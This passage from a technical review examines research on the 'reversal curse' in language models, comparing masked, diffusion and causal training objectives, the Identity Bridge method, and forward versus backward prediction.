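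The training objective therefore matters more than the mask. A model that combines bidirectional attention with next-token prediction, like the one Ewer and colleagues trained, should still fail on reversed facts, because it is never trained to predict an earlier token from a later one. But the causal mask makes the remedy more awkward, because the training text has to present the later words first.

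### When the model never has to predict the source

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested more directly what makes reversal work in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). They call the first entity in a training sentence the source and the other the target. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction, and the models had to produce the source from the target.

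Ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. The other methods were masked-token prediction with bidirectional attention and the method by Pan and colleagues, which adds masked copies to a causal decoder's training text. Accuracy on reversed questions was:

| Test | Masked-token prediction | Causal decoder with masked copies | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal (three-token facts) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
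| Nonsense Entities (comparisons between invented things) | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity (names and descriptions) | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the best evidence about the cause. The bidirectional models could read both entities in every training sentence, but they didn't learn to predict the source from the target when training never required it. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same effect in the forward direction, where a bidirectional model that always saw the target but never had to predict it couldn't complete even the sentence it had trained on.

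The encoder's higher scores don't show how much bidirectional attention contributes. On Simple Reversal, where the models were trained from scratch, the gap between the two methods almost disappears. The other two tests compare BERT-Large, an encoder with 340 million parameters, with Gemma 3 4B, a much larger decoder with different pretraining. The masking rates also differed, at 15% for BERT and from 5% to 95% for Gemma.

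### Evidence for two separate entries

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact and read it either way, or store two separate associations. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared hidden activations at the answer position, averaging over 20 facts. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the bidirectional model, they were much further apart than the activations for the same fact with and without a blank.

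Even if the activations for a fact and its reverse are far apart, they could have a regular relationship, such as a fixed shift that turns any fact into its reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between separate facts. In the causal model, the classifier couldn't distinguish a reversal from a switch to an unrelated fact. In the bidirectional model, it mostly confused reversals with switches to other facts about the same source.

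They conclude that both methods store two entries. The evidence is suggestive, but they acknowledge that a linear classifier could miss a more complicated relationship. The two activations also have to produce different answers, B and A, so they would probably differ even if the model used a shared store. The paper is also inconsistent about which method groups facts more strongly by subject, which makes its more detailed comparison of the two less reliable.

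Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the models with prompts that put the target in the wrong role. For example, after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They had therefore learned more than that A and B belong together.

### How a masked diffusion model can reuse a fact

Masked diffusion models suffer less from the reversal curse, and the usual explanation is that they learn to fill in any blank. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this is incomplete. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to fill the blank in "blank is B", where the evidence is on the right. In the reversed question, "B is blank", the evidence is on the left. The training objective doesn't explain why learning to fill the first blank should help with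 the second.

Their theory uses a model with a single attention layer. The score for answer A at blank position $i$ is

$$z_i(A) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, Y_{A,x_k}$$

where $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention from the blank to position $k$. The table $Y$ combines the model's input, value and output matrices, and $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly reading B supports answering A. The argument then has three steps:

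1. **Storage.** Training on "blank is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$ and lowers the corresponding entry for every wrong answer. Rotary encodings affect queries and keys but not values, so the entry doesn't depend on where B stands.
2. **Access.** The question "B is blank" uses the same entry with a different attention weight. If $Y_{A,B}$ is 6 and the blank gives B half of its attention in the forward order and 30% in the reverse order, B adds 3 to A's score in one case and 1.8 in the other. Under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores before the softmax are positively correlated between the two orders.
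3. **Learning.** A small training step on the forward blank also reduces the error on the reversed one, at least through the column of $Y$ that belongs to B.

The third step follows from the gradients of the two losses with respect to that column. Their inner product is

$$\alpha_B^{\text{fwd}}\,\alpha_B^{\text{rev}}\left[(1-p_A)(1-p'_A) + \sum_{C \ne A} p_C\, p'_C\right]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities in the forward and reversed prompts. Every part of this is positive, so both losses push the column in broadly the same direction.

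Training a causal model on "A is B" teaches it to predict B from A, which raises $Y_{B,A}$, but the reversed question needs $Y_{A,B}$. In the theory of the diffusion model, predicting A from B uses the same entry in two positions, while predicting B from A uses a different entry. The theory is therefore consistent with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe.

Jeon and colleagues tested the theory on sequences that contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and placeholder zeros. In training, the lowercase letter always came first. The models then had to fill in the lowercase letter when the uppercase letter came first. One-layer diffusion models with rotary encodings succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases, depending on sequence length, while causal models succeeded in 0%.

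The theory also predicts that the type of position encoding should matter. Learned absolute position vectors affect the values, so the stored evidence partly depends on position. ALiBi's distance penalty leaves the part of the attention score that depends on the tokens unchanged. Accuracy on reversed sequences was:

| Sequence length | Absolute positions | Rotary | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
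| 20 | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

All these models scored above 97% in the forward order and differed only in their encoding, so this is good evidence for the mechanism in small models. Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on forward statements about parents and children also steadily raised the probability of correct reversed answers, though this probability stayed below the forward one. The proofs don't cover models with many layers.

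The letter task contains no relation words, so a model can solve it by ignoring the order. Ignoring the order would be a mistake with "Alice likes Bob", which doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the reverse of "child", or when it will wrongly reverse a fact.

### Causal models that do learn to reverse

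Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a causal model to answer reversed questions without changing its mask or objective. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented couples, using question-and-answer versions of these statements:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (Repeated six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
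- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two, called the Identity Bridge, add no information about who is married to whom. Even so, the model learned to answer about 50% of questions such as who Bob's wife is, compared with none when it was trained on only the forward facts.

A simplified version of their theory shows how such empty statements can help. Take one couple, leave out the relation words, and write the strength of each association in a table:

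| | Given Alice | Given Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer Alice | 1 (bridge) | $x$ (reversed fact) |
| Answer Bob | 1 (forward fact) | 1 (bridge) |

In the one-layer model that they analyse, gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a table's singular values and tends to be small when the rows resemble each other. Without the bridge, the two cells marked "bridge" are zero. The norm is then $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so the model doesn't store the reversed fact. With the bridge, the norm for $x$ up to 1 is

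$$\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$$

It falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$ and then rises, so filling in the reversed fact gives the simplest table. The full proof also assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites and that attention divides evenly between the name and the relation.

The recipe is fragile in practice. The plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all in the language model. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but only 10% for names of three tokens. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and fell to 12% at the lowest value tested. The model sometimes learned to copy the name from the question instead, and answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

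Ma and colleagues say they don't train on reversed facts, and no training sentence gives Bob's name and has the model predict his wife. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" does train the model to predict Alice after the word "wife", with Bob described as "Alice's husband". The result is therefore compatible with the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that the model has to be trained to predict the source.

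In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) provide stronger evidence against a built-in limit. They trained ordinary causal transformers on facts in which every person and relation had its own single vector. The models saw many facts in both directions and had to reverse others they had seen in only one direction. The mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) was between 0.81 and 0.98 in models with 1 to 18 layers. When each person instead had a two-token name, and each token also appeared in other people's names, accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0%.

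Wang and Sun suggest two reasons for this collapse. A model represents a person in its lower layers when it processes the name and in its upper layers when it is about to output the name, and nothing in training links the two. Representations of people with overlapping names also share parts of the network, so learning about one person interferes with what is stored about another. When they trained the model to predict representations of entities instead of the tokens in their names, it learned to reverse facts. Giving each name a separate memory slot improved reversal further. Both changes required knowing in advance where the entities were in the text.

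The next-token models in Coda-Forno and colleagues' Simple Reversal test failed even though each entity was a single token. Wang and Sun used more entities and trained for 3 million steps, which may explain their better results. They also reported each model's best score on the test facts at any point in training, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

These experiments show that a causal model can reverse a fact even if training never showed that fact in reverse. They also weaken Kitouni and colleagues' description of the reversal curse as an inherent failure of next-token prediction, since both successful methods used that objective. But the methods worked only with special data or simplified names. Training a causal model to predict the next token of ordinary text does little to make its knowledge reversible, so the model is still expected to fail at reversing facts.

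### Reading text backwards or in shuffled order

If each training direction teaches different predictions, one direction might also be easier to learn. In theory, the total probability of a text doesn't depend on the order in which a model predicts its tokens. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved this from the chain rule of probability. For any reordering $\sigma$ of the positions,

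$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p\big(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big)$$

In the earlier example, the forward calculation gives 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the backward one gives 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009. Perplexity depends only on the text's total probability and its length, so it should also be the same in every order.

Luo and colleagues then trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The models had 124, 355 or 774 million parameters and read the text forwards, backwards or in a shuffled order, with three random initializations for each combination. On new text, the forward and backward models had very similar perplexities, which correlated above 0.99 across passages. But the forward models were consistently slightly better, and their lead grew with model size, from 0.19 to 0.67 standard deviations. Models trained on shuffled text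 were more than two standard deviations worse at every size.

The theorem holds for exact probabilities, so these gaps reflect what the models failed to learn. Luo and colleagues attribute them to attention. Forward and backward models both attended most to nearby tokens and those at the far end of the context, while models trained on shuffled text spread their attention more widely in the early and middle layers. This doesn't establish that attention caused the gaps, because shuffling separates words that belong together, which makes the text harder to learn and would also change where a model attends.

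An earlier paper, *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024), had found a small but consistent advantage for forward prediction across languages and model sizes. It proposed that some patterns are harder to compute in one direction. For example, if a text lists two large prime numbers and then their product, predicting the product from the primes takes one multiplication, whereas predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it.

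Luo and colleagues object that this study and several others didn't compare the same sequences in both directions. Some researchers retrained the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on reversed text. Others left out the start-of-text marker, so the forward calculation omitted the probability of the first token and the backward calculation omitted the probability of the last. The forward advantage remained after Luo and colleagues corrected these problems, but forward and backward models didn't differ significantly on a test of predicting neuroscience results.

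In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) makes the stronger claim that training on a text and training on its reversal are the same problem apart from relabelling. But the proof reverses the causal mask along with the text, so the model still makes its original forward predictions. The proof therefore doesn't show that training a model to predict text backward is as easy as training it to predict forward, and the models Luo and colleagues trained suggest that it isn't.

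Forward and backward models with similar perplexities can still differ in which questions they answer correctly. If the training text always names Uriah Hawthorne before *Abyssal Melodies*, a backward model learns to predict the composer from the work. It should therefore answer correctly when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, which a forward model can't, but fail when asked what Hawthorne composed.
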